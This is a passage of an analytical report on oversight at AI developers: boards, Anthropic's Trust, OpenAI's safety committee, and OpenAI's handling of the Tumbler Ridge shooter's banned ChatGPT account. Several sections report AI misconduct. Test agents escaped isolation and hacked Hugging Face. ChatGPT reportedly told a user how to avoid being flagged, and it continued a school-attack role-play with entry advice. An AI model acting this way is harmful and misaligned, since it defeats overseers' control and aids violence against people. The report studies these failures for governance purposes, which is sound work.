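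The institute's recommendations are more useful here than its grades. It recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. It also criticizes the industry's frameworks for sometimes failing to make clear who has the authority to decide, and says it is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a launch without the executives' agreement.

### Anthropic's executives, directors and trustees

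Stelling and colleagues assessed the May 2025 version (2.2) of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that version, staff wrote one report on a model's dangerous capabilities and another on its safeguards for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided whether to go ahead. The two executives then shared the decision and the reports with the board and the Trust. The directors voted on changes to the policy, and the company had to consult the trustees about them, but Stelling and colleagues mention no vote by either group on individual releases.

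The Responsible Scaling Officer approved training and release decisions and made sure the work had enough resources. According to the study, it was unclear whether this officer was supposed to make decisions or challenge them. Under Schuett's test, anyone who approves releases is part of operations, so someone else would have to provide the independent check. Anthropic promised roughly annual reviews by outsiders, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that the officer had received a safeguards report without assessing whether the safeguards worked.

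Anthropic released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute calls it a "walk-back" on the company's promises to pause and wants Anthropic to reverse it. The institute makes the same complaint about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and notes that some of these companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Weakening these promises also weakens directors, because a director can argue for delaying a launch much more easily if the company has already said publicly that it would wait.

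Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to offer shares to the public, led to closer press coverage of its governance. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee. The committee's two members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The report doesn't describe the committee's powers.

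Neither member is an Anthropic executive, so this may be the independent committee of directors that Anthropic promised in the White House Accord to designate. If the two members disagreed, they would presumably have to take the matter to the full board. Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines and vaccines, which is good preparation for deciding whether a product is safe enough to launch, but less obviously useful for judging whether a customer who writes violent messages is planning real violence.

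### How the Trust works

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the trust's design. Five trustees with no financial interest in the company hold a special Class T stock, which lets them elect and remove certain directors and entitles them to notice of some major changes to the business. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, now sits on OpenAI's SSC.

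The Trust gained its power in stages. When it appointed Narasimhan in April 2026, directors it had chosen became a majority of the seven-member board, according to R&D World's *Anthropic’s oversight trust just hit majority control* (2026). The trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risk, CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports. They can't dismiss the chief executive themselves and would have to act through the directors, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains.

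The Trust's majority on Anthropic's board may be less secure than it sounds. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust elects three directors and other shareholders elect three. The Trust nominates a seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, will sit on that committee.

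Suppose the board votes on whether to delay a dangerous model. The Trust's three directors vote to delay, but the three shareholder-elected directors and the seventh director vote to launch. If Head Topics is right, the trustees can't replace the seventh director unless the nominating committee agrees. They can replace their own three directors, but those three already voted the way the trustees wanted.

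Shareholders can also change the Trust itself. The 2023 design included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defended these provisions by saying the Trust was an experiment that might need correcting. That is a fair reason to allow changes, but it matters who can make them. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust. If so, the trustees can resist outside investors but not the founders and employees acting together.

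The Trust seems to have little to do with bans. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it didn't expect the trustees to intervene in "day-to-day decisions", and closing one account is surely one of those. A rule about when to call the police is less obviously routine, but Anthropic's examples of the Trust's concerns were testing models for catastrophic risks and protecting them against hostile states, not dealing with violent customers. Anthropic's description of its appeals process mentions no one above the Safeguards team.

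### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

These four companies' frameworks give directors less to do. The details below come from the versions that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since updated theirs, so some of these gaps may have closed.

Microsoft was the clearest about which managers are responsible for AI risk. It delegates this responsibility to designated senior executives, and it was the only one of the 12 to score 75% for this. It also subjects its framework to independent internal audit, which could give the directors information that doesn't come through management. However, the study did not establish whether the auditors examine the risks or only check that staff followed the procedure.

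Meta's framework mentions a specific leadership team and commits the company to stop developing a model if safeguards fail. The commitment applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta could continue if a competitor's model were already just as dangerous. At Google DeepMind, unnamed "governance bodies" review updates to the framework. That is a much narrower task than reviewing a launch, and the Future of Life Institute couldn't identify anyone who could independently block a launch.

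xAI's text was the weakest. Under it, the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if a risk is "material and unjustifiable", but is not required to. The study found no structured reporting of risks to senior managers or the board. The institute adds that nothing links a breach of xAI's danger thresholds to its release decisions.

In the table, "not stated" means that a framework does not address the point. "Not examined" means that the point was not checked, and the answer may well be in the company's other documents.

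| Developer | Who oversees safety | What they can block | Who reports to them | Role in bans, appeals or police referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Board, with a safety and risk committee; the Trust elects most directors | Full board can overrule management; committee's own powers not examined | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 policy | Safeguards team reviews appeals; directors' role not examined |
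| Google DeepMind | Unnamed "governance bodies" review the framework | Unclear whether any body can halt a launch without executives | Not examined | Not examined |
| Meta | A leadership team | Company promises to stop development if safeguards fail; board's role not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| Microsoft | Designated senior executives, with internal audit | Framework sets criteria for releases; board's role not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
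| xAI | Few details | Company "may" shut a system down | Not stated | Not examined |

The last column is the emptiest, partly because companies are more likely to put their rules on bans and appeals in their terms of use and help pages than in safety frameworks. Their rules on police referrals may not be public at all. Microsoft's directors, for example, could have a say over bans even though a document about biological weapons doesn't mention it.

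The White House Accord could soon change board oversight of releases. Every company compared here except Microsoft signed it. If the signatories create the board committees they promised, such committees will go from rare to standard within a year or two, though they may not have any power to stop a launch.

### Choosing the directors or blocking the decision

A company could have trustees who elect directors without having a committee that can veto launches, or the reverse. The trustees choose the people who will make decisions, often years before anyone knows what those decisions will be, while the committee considers a particular launch and can stop it.

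Anthropic's case for the Trust is based on directors' incentives. Shareholders normally elect directors, can remove and sue them, and often pay them in shares, all of which pushes directors towards profit. The public would suffer most from a dangerous model but has none of these powers. A director chosen by trustees with no financial stake in the company has less to fear from disappointing investors.

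The Trust's influence also extends to everything the board controls, including the budget for human reviewers and the rules for calling the police. This influence does not depend on whether "deployment" includes banning users, the question that leaves the SSC's authority over bans in doubt.

Electing directors is a slow way for trustees to stop a decision. Suppose managers plan to launch a model on Friday and the trustees think it could help someone make a pathogen. The trustees can try to persuade the directors to stop the launch. If that fails, they would have to remove directors, find qualified replacements and hope the new board would vote to stop it, all before Friday.

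If Anthropic's trustees replaced directors to stop a profitable launch, they would also provoke resistance. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, pressure from investors and staff put him back in charge within five days, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts. Anthropic's general counsel assured worried clients and investors that the same thing couldn't happen at his company, but replacing directors to stop a launch would test that assurance.

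The Trust's effectiveness also depends on whom it appoints. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The directors Anthropic has publicly identified as the Trust's appointees lend some support to this view. Jay Kreps runs the software company Confluent, Reed Hastings co-founded Netflix, and Narasimhan runs Novartis. All three have extensive experience running large companies, but none is known for work on AI safety.

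A veto is much better suited to the launch on Friday than the power to fire the company's leaders. Managers know in advance whose consent they need, and the committee can refuse it without firing anybody. Directors should be more willing to use a veto because it only delays the launch. Outsiders can also learn more from a veto, at least if the company discloses how often the committee has used it.

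The veto covers only the decisions in its terms, and its holders need the courage to use it. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target. Committee members who depend on the chief executive's allies for their seats would probably fail that test, so independent appointments help. But even well-chosen directors may hear about a launch only after managers have announced the date if they have no right to approve it.

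OpenAI's governance documents provide for both controls, through its nonprofit and the Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic's trustees are more independent than the nonprofit's directors, because they are separate from the company's board and have no stake in the company. OpenAI's veto, however, is better documented.

Neither control fits account bans very well. Bans are too numerous and urgent for a veto to be practical. Directors chosen by the Trust have enough authority to set enforcement policy, but even if they were entirely independent of investors, they could go years without hearing about any threatening users if nobody had told management to report such cases.

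## The account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

AI developers publish little about who controls bans and police referrals, so the best evidence comes from the most fully documented ban. In June 2025, OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and chose not to tell the police about her. On 10 February 2026, she killed eight people.

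OpenAI has confirmed the outline of the story. Unnamed insiders told reporters about an argument among the company's staff. The victims' lawyers make further claims about who settled that argument. OpenAI denies some of these claims, and no court has ruled on them.

### What OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI's software flagged the account, and reviewers then read the conversations. Staff considered alerting the police but decided the messages didn't justify it, as the company acknowledged in CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*. They closed the account for breaking the rules on violence and took no further action.

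Van Rootselaar then opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching repeat offenders missed. The company found it only after she was publicly named as the killer, according to the letter quoted in Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*.

She killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. The attack injured another 27 people, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

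OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting. The public learned of the ban the following week, when the Wall Street Journal reported it and the company confirmed the report. Canadian ministers called OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa on 24 February and said afterwards that the meeting had disappointed them. Two days later, OpenAI's Ann O'Leary wrote to the ministers with several admissions and promises. Sam Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police.

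These admissions embarrass OpenAI, so there is little reason to doubt them. The company's explanation for its decision calls for more caution, because the company is also using it as its defence in court.

### How the referral threshold changed

Global News quotes OpenAI as saying it hadn't seen "credible or imminent planning" of real violence in the conversations. Giansante quotes the requirement as "credible *and* imminent planning". If the policy required both, reviewers had to dismiss a credible plan for an attack three months away, but they should have referred it if either was enough. The public accounts don't establish which version staff applied in June 2025, or whether they all applied the same one.

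Under the policy on OpenAI's website at the time of the disclosure, if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company "may refer it to law enforcement", as CP24 quotes it. By April 2026, OpenAI's wording was "we notify law enforcement" when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk. The earlier wording left staff free to do nothing even after they had found an imminent threat, while the later wording reads like a commitment.

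According to O'Leary's letter, the main change made the criteria more flexible about users who don't name a target, a weapon and a date. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement helped revise the criteria. O'Leary also claims in the letter that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today.

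That last claim is hard to check because the people making it knew what Van Rootselaar had done, and almost anyone who knew that would want to refer her. A fair test would put her conversations, without her name, among those of other users banned for violence and ask reviewers who didn't recognise the case to apply the new criteria. OpenAI hasn't described such a test.

The magazine Mother Jones reported that OpenAI banned the first account because Van Rootselaar had discussed an attack on a "famous real-world mall", according to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*. If so, she had named a target, and her case must have failed to meet the old criteria for some other reason. Perhaps she gave no date, or reviewers thought she was fantasising. In that case, allowing for users who don't name a target wouldn't by itself have changed the result.

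### The dispute among OpenAI's staff

The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Mint, reported on the disagreement behind decisions like this one. At the summer 2025 meeting on about ten cases, the investigators wanted far more than the 15 to 30 referrals a year that OpenAI was then making. That was fewer than one referral a year for every three million people, since the service had more than 100 million users.

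The legal team's case for more privacy reportedly echoed views Altman had expressed inside the company. OpenAI's worry about unannounced police visits to young people is also a serious argument. A teenager who writes violent fiction, or confides an ugly thought to a chatbot because he has nobody else to tell, may not do so again after police search his bedroom.

Two of the cases from the meeting show how difficult it was to decide when to contact the police. OpenAI had contacted them about a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be using ChatGPT to plan a school shooting. It didn't contact them about the Texas teenager who role-played an attack on his school, although he uploaded pictures of himself holding a gun and photos of cheerleaders he wanted to imagine killing, in addition to the map of the building. ChatGPT continued the role-play for hours, advising him where to enter and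 what to say when the police arrived.

OpenAI's leaders made the same decision about Van Rootselaar and the Texas teenager. She later carried out an attack, but as far as OpenAI's employees know, he never has. Yet his file looks worse than hers on the reported details. He had uploaded a plan of his school, whereas OpenAI says she never mentioned hers in more than 10,000 messages. A reviewer comparing the two files could easily have judged him more likely to kill.

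Mint doesn't place Van Rootselaar's account among the ten cases. It reports separately that over several days she described gun violence, that some employees thought this might signal real violence and wanted to alert the police, and that OpenAI's leaders decided against it. All of this comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter. Employees who were overruled are more likely to talk to reporters than those who got their way, so the lawyers' case may have been stronger than the report makes it seem.

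### Who made the decision

The plaintiffs go further than the insiders, alleging that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team concluded that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), the plaintiffs say two employees who reviewed the account made this recommendation.

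Thirty complaints filed on 2 September 2026 allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled the investigators, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). Chris Lehane leads that team. One complaint alleges that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it. The lawyers make this claim "on information and belief", meaning that they think it is true but don't have direct knowledge of it.

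OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. He said the investigators don't report to Lehane and that political and public relations considerations play no part in these decisions. The investigators and the legal department report to Kwon. The statement Bond quotes doesn't address the claim about Altman.

Brian Fishman, who heads OpenAI's policy on strategic risks, described the process to the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the murder of three girls in 2024. He said experts in the legal team make the judgment calls, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*. That summary gives the wrong month for the Tumbler Ridge attack, so other details may also be wrong, but it fits Kwon's account of who reports to whom.

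Even if Kwon and Fishman are right, the arrangement is a weak check. Investigators who think the lawyers have wrongly blocked a referral can appeal to Kwon, who is also the lawyers' boss. He may judge these disputes fairly, but he is responsible for both teams' work, and nobody has described a way to appeal his decisions to someone who isn't.

No role for the board or the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is documented in this case. The reported allegations concern executives. Altman was also a director in June 2025, but the plaintiffs accuse him of approving the decision as chief executive, and he had left the SSC the year before. Neither Kwon's statement nor the reports of Fishman's testimony mention directors. In the published passages of the letter, O'Leary credits outside experts, not a committee, with helping to revise the threshold.

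The simplest explanation for the silence is that there was no review by independent directors. OpenAI had good reason to mention any such review, since it was defending itself against the charge that executives had put the company's image first. The lack of a review would also fit the SSC's published remit, which centres on model releases. But the silence isn't proof, because the board's minutes are private and the lawsuits are at an early stage.

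### The lawsuits

The families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026. The September complaints came from people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the September suits because it had walked away from mediation, according to *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

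The province filed its own suit on 21 September. It accuses OpenAI of negligence and seeks damages for the costs of the attack, including replacing the school. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the province also wants a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. If the province won that order, a judge would set part of a policy that neither the board nor the SSC is known to have discussed. The local school district has also sued, and by November there were 41 cases before Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley in the federal court in San Francisco.

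OpenAI argues that the cases belong in British Columbia, according to *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Proctor, 2026). The province says it sued in California because executives at the company's headquarters there decided not to report the user. Corley scheduled a hearing on this dispute for 17 December.

In November, OpenAI also asked Corley to dismiss all 41 cases on the merits. One plaintiff, the husband of a victim, had invoked California psychotherapists' duty to protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI replied that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, so it had no duty to warn anyone. It also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots, and that ChatGPT is an online service, not a "product" that can be defective.

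OpenAI apologised in April for not calling the police and argued in November that the law hadn't required it to. The two positions are consistent, but together they leave the referral threshold as a voluntary commitment that only OpenAI enforces. A ruling that OpenAI had a duty to warn would change this and also help a shareholder who sued the directors.

The company also cites usage figures, reported by Infobae, that show Van Rootselaar sending about 30 messages a day on average from January to October 2025 and about three a day from November. The figures cover time before and after the June ban, so they seem to combine both accounts. The drop suggests that ChatGPT mattered less to her as the attack approached, but it doesn't show that the remaining messages were harmless, and she might also have become more careful about what she wrote.

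Mother Jones reported that, after the ban, ChatGPT told her how to "never get flagged again" by presenting violent situations as fictional and leaving out real places. If this is accurate, the lack of any reference to her school is much less reassuring.

The evidence may soon be public. OpenAI wanted to keep the conversations sealed, partly to protect the RCMP's investigation, but Corley noted that no Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that her order of 3 December required the parties to file nearly unredacted complaints on 8 December. She allowed them to redact instructions for making weapons and one person's name. The full logs, more than 29,000 messages over 4,000 pages, will go through a separate redaction process.

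The logs will help outsiders judge whether reviewers should have seen a credible threat. They won't show why the company's leaders decided against a referral, or whether any director heard about it. The plaintiffs would need internal emails, minutes and sworn testimony to find that out, and they will probably get those only if the cases survive OpenAI's motions.

### Canada's response

Canadian law didn't clearly require OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar. In response to O'Leary's letter, Eby demanded a national minimum threshold for reporting, arguing that companies can't be trusted to set their own thresholds when they face no consequences for failing to meet them. Justice Minister Sean Fraser threatened legislation if OpenAI didn't change quickly. According to Giansante, Altman and Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, also discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and advise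 whether to notify the police. This would add judgment from outside the company, but the experts could assess only what OpenAI's software and staff passed on to them.

The government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026, according to *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* (Ridder, 2026). The bill would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly. They would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and have protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence. *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (Bruno, 2026) adds that a new Digital Safety Commission would oversee the rules and that companies would publish plans with evidence that their safety measures work.

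These duties mostly concern what a chatbot tells its user. In a crisis, for example, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to human help. Published descriptions of the bill don't mention a duty to call the police or a role for directors. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

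After the Mother Jones report in September, Sharma asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to make people and companies accountable for what their AI does. Fraser's office replied that the criminal law already applies to technology companies. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, agrees that existing offences and Bill C-34 would be enough. The bill wasn't yet law on 29 September, when Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn. According to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026), he might have meant this bill or a separate one.

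If the law set a threshold for when the company must call the police, as Eby wants, the board would have less to decide, although somebody would still have to check that staff were following it. Until such a law exists, OpenAI decides when to call, and there is no public evidence that this decision has moved from executives to directors since the shooting.

Solomon's office said in September that OpenAI was in direct contact with the RCMP's cybercrime centre and had reviewed past cases, but that it was too early to call these steps sufficient. The Canadian AI Safety Institute is reviewing OpenAI's practices. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has separately ordered the company to hand over records for an investigation into how ChatGPT used personal data in its replies.

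### Where a rule could have changed the outcome

Van Rootselaar's file is public only because of the attack, so everyone who reads it now knows the outcome. Reporters and courts have no similar reason to look at banned users who frightened a reviewer and then did nothing. One attack after a decision not to refer therefore can't establish that the threshold was wrong. Judging the threshold would require knowing how many users OpenAI banned for violence in the same period, how many of them reviewers wanted to report, and what those users did next. OpenAI's review of past cases may have produced some of these figures. If so, publishing them would help the public assess the threshold more than further argument over one account would.

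With that caution, there were several points between June 2025 and February 2026 at which stronger oversight might have made a difference.

A committee could have approved the threshold before the case arose. Directors reading it closely might have noticed the difference between "and" and "or", or asked what "imminent" was supposed to exclude. It is less clear that they would have chosen a looser rule, because the legal team's arguments were respectable, the chief executive reportedly shared them, and no massacre had yet shown how much harm a missed case could do. Management later loosened the criteria without any known board involvement, so the change did not require a committee.

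An escalation rule looks more promising. Under such a rule, the chair of a board committee would hear within 48 hours about every referral that a reviewer recommended and a manager rejected. OpenAI could easily have run this in 2025. Even if managers had rejected three recommendations for each one they accepted, the chair would have seen fewer than two cases a week. The chair would also have heard in time, since the attack came almost eight months after the ban.

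The rule may not have applied to this account, because it is disputed whether reviewers recommended a referral. The plaintiffs say they did, but OpenAI has confirmed only that staff considered one. A manager could also avoid the rule by settling the disagreement in conversation before anyone wrote down a recommendation. A better rule would let any reviewer who still disagreed escalate the case personally.

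The chair would then have seen the same ambiguous messages as everyone else. She might have agreed with the lawyers, particularly if she had just read the Texas file. An outsider could at least have asked whether anyone had consulted an expert on threats of violence, which is easy and intrudes on nobody.

Even a referral might not have prevented the attack. CP24 reports that the police had already dealt with Van Rootselaar several times and had apprehended her more than once under the Mental Health Act. Eby believes that the killings could have been prevented, but Bruno warns against assuming that one report would certainly have prevented them, which is the safer position. If, for illustration, there was an even chance that the chair would overrule management, an even chance that the police would then act, and an even chance that their action would stop her, the rule would have had a one-in-eight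 chance of preventing the attack. That would still be a large reduction in the risk of eight deaths, and it would take very little of a director's time.

Her history with the police also supports a lower threshold for referral. OpenAI's reviewers had her messages but presumably didn't know that officers had been to see her. The officers, who knew about her mental health, didn't know about the messages. Only a referral would have combined what they knew. A company that waits until the conversations alone prove an imminent threat ignores the possibility that the police already have the rest of the evidence.

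Neither an approved threshold nor an escalation rule would have found the second account, because no employee knew it existed. An audit might have helped indirectly, since directors could have insisted on better detection if auditors had tested how often users banned for violence returned and told a committee that many did. In a letter sent only after the attack, O'Leary promised to strengthen the detection system and periodically reassess the thresholds at which the software flags violence.

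OpenAI's clearest missed opportunity came when it revised its criteria. O'Leary wrote on 26 February 2026 that the company had done this "several months ago", which puts the change before the attack. OpenAI didn't answer when Global News asked for the date. The company says Van Rootselaar's conversations met the new standard. But she was already banned, so her file wouldn't have come up for review again unless somebody went back to it. There is no public sign that anyone did until after the attack, in which she killed eight people.

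A committee asked to approve the new criteria would have had good reason to ask management about the people the company had decided not to report under the old ones. Reviewing every account banned for violence might have taken too long, but staff could have started with the accounts that a colleague had wanted to refer. That list was probably short, since there were 15 to 30 referrals a year.

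## How OpenAI's board and safety committee have used their powers

There is no public sign that any director took part in OpenAI's decision about Jesse Van Rootselaar. The directors have used their powers on larger matters. The board dismissed the chief executive in November 2023, and by May 2026 the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had twice formally asked the company to delay models. These episodes have little to do with account bans or police referrals, but they give some idea of how far managers and staff will follow directors.

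### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which then controlled the whole organisation, dismissed Sam Altman. The directors said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", according to Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*. Employees protested, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back in charge five days later. Natasha McCauley, a director since 2018, resigned after his return, the Californian news site Piedmont Exedra reports.

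More of the directors' account emerged in 2026, at the trial of OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. "We did not have a high degree of confidence that we were informed," McCauley testified, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. She worried more because she expected the stakes to rise. Ilya Sutskever, another of the directors who removed Altman, had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth.

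Another view is that the directors caused their own defeat. Sutskever had a year to collect examples, yet the board's public explanation was one vague sentence, and Quartz notes that the exact reasons remained unclear. Musk's lawyers had an interest in making Altman look untrustworthy, since they argued that he had kept the board from doing its job. OpenAI replied that Musk was mainly trying to damage a competitor of his own AI company. The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but it ruled on Musk's claims about the charity, not on whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

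OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but they couldn't make the decision last because the company needed its employees and its investors' money. It is less clear whether every board would have failed in the same position. If the employees would have backed Altman whatever the directors told them, the SSC's authority depends a good deal on his tolerance. If the employees rebelled because nobody gave them a proper reason, a committee that could show them specific test results could expect more cooperation.

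Directors would probably meet less resistance to smaller decisions. Few employees would threaten to resign because a committee held back a model for a month, and fewer still because it told reviewers to refer more users to the police. But McCauley's complaint about being badly informed applies just as much to small decisions.

### Two formal delays

Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, testified at the same trial on 12 May 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes him from the transcript as saying "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models many other times by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that it had met no pushback when it used its authority.

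This testimony is the best public evidence that the SSC does more than approve what management proposes. Kolter gave it under oath, in a trial where lawyers could question him. But he had some reason to present his own committee as effective, and his account leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge it. Not For Private Gain welcomes the testimony but points out that the public lacks details of when and why the committee used these powers. The quoted passage also doesn't identify the models or distinguish a two-day delay to finish a test from a two-month delay to rebuild the safeguards.

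It would also help to know how many models the committee reviewed. It had held the power to delay releases for about 20 months when Kolter testified. If it reviewed ten models in that time, it formally delayed as many as a fifth of them; if it reviewed 40, closer to a twentieth. The informal delays could matter more than either figure suggests, because managers who know the committee will ask for certain data may start collecting it earlier.

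The lack of pushback may mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that the committee asks only for delays they don't much mind. Kolter spoke of requests, and agreeing to a request doesn't show how managers would respond to an order. A better test would be a delay that the committee imposed despite the chief executive's opposition.

The dates could also matter legally, because the SSC's contractual approval right depends on the committee's practice before the October 2025 restructuring. If either delay came before then, it would help establish that the right covers releases.

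Quartz identifies one model that the committee reviewed, o1-preview, which OpenAI launched in September 2024. The review came before the launch, and therefore before the committee became independent. Altman and several employees were probably still members then, so the review is weak evidence of how the present committee works.

In testimony more relevant to bans, Kolter included teams that focus on investigations among OpenAI's safety groups, which total about 200 people, according to Lopatto and Field (2026) in The Verge's trial coverage. These teams may be the people who read the conversations of users like Van Rootselaar. If so, the SSC's chair regards their work as part of safety, which slightly supports a broad reading of his committee's remit. But he was describing the company's staff rather than listing the teams that report to him.

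### Who told the committee about Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Staff had noticed signs of trouble for weeks, so the incident is a useful test of whether warnings reach the directors.

According to Not For Private Gain, which draws on OpenAI's disclosures and press reports, agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating since 12 May, by coincidence the day Kolter testified. An OpenAI team noticed this in May but didn't understand its significance. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to the company's own evaluation, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the cyber evaluations three days later.

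The attack then took place over a weekend. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in and reported it to law enforcement. One OpenAI employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

Not For Private Gain doesn't know whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier failures. OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards. If the committee heard nothing until July, it had no chance to question the decision to resume testing, even though it has the power to halt a release. If it heard earlier, the public should know what it asked. OpenAI's silence is consistent with the campaigners' suspicion of weak oversight but doesn't prove it.

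The warnings in May and June failed in different ways. In May, nobody recognised the danger, so a committee couldn't have expected staff to report it. By 27 June, the responders had made the connection but judged that the evaluation could continue. A rule requiring them to report "serious" incidents wouldn't have helped, because they didn't think this one was serious enough to stop the evaluation. Requiring a report whenever an agent was found outside its permitted environment would have left less to their judgment.

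An escalation rule for police referrals could fail in the same way. Managers usually reject a referral because they don't find the threat credible, so if they must tell the committee about "credible" threats that they chose not to report, they will tell it about hardly any. A better rule would require them to tell the committee whenever they reject a reviewer's recommendation to refer a threat to the police.

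The committee also depends on teams that the company can reorganise. Kolter's list in May included the preparedness team, which dealt with OpenAI's framework for severe risks. OpenAI dissolved that team shortly before the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year after the restructuring. Other teams may have taken over the work. Kolter said this had happened with some research from two safety teams that OpenAI disbanded earlier. Still, a committee of part-time directors ought to hear about such a change before it happens, because it affects who will report problems to them.

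The SSC oversees an investigation that may have to examine the SSC itself, and its members are poorly placed to judge whether they should have asked more questions in June. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated how the agents reasoned and worked together, but not who told the directors what.

California's lawsuit may produce better evidence. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI says it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem since the attack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state also claims in its complaint that OpenAI told the attorney general's office about more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing. No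 court has ruled on these claims. But if OpenAI could compile such a list for the state, it could have compiled one for its own committee. Since the nonprofit is also a defendant, the state's lawyers have good reason to ask for the committee's records.

### The pauses after the attack

OpenAI slowed its work several times after the attack. On 18 August, it announced new safeguards and said it was slowing its training in the meantime. It restarted its largest training run ten days later. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it later called a real competitive cost. Late that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal safety tests.

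The present evidence doesn't show that the committee used its powers in any of these decisions. Not For Private Gain attributes the August measures to the company, and The Free Press Journal attributes the September pause to it too. Kolter testified about his two formal requests in May, before any of these decisions, so the requests can't include them.

The shelved release most closely matches a use of the committee's documented power, but managers might have withdrawn the model before the SSC reviewed it, possibly because they expected the committee to refuse. In that case, the committee would have affected the outcome without making a formal request. Counting formal delays can therefore understate a committee's influence, and counting pauses can overstate it.

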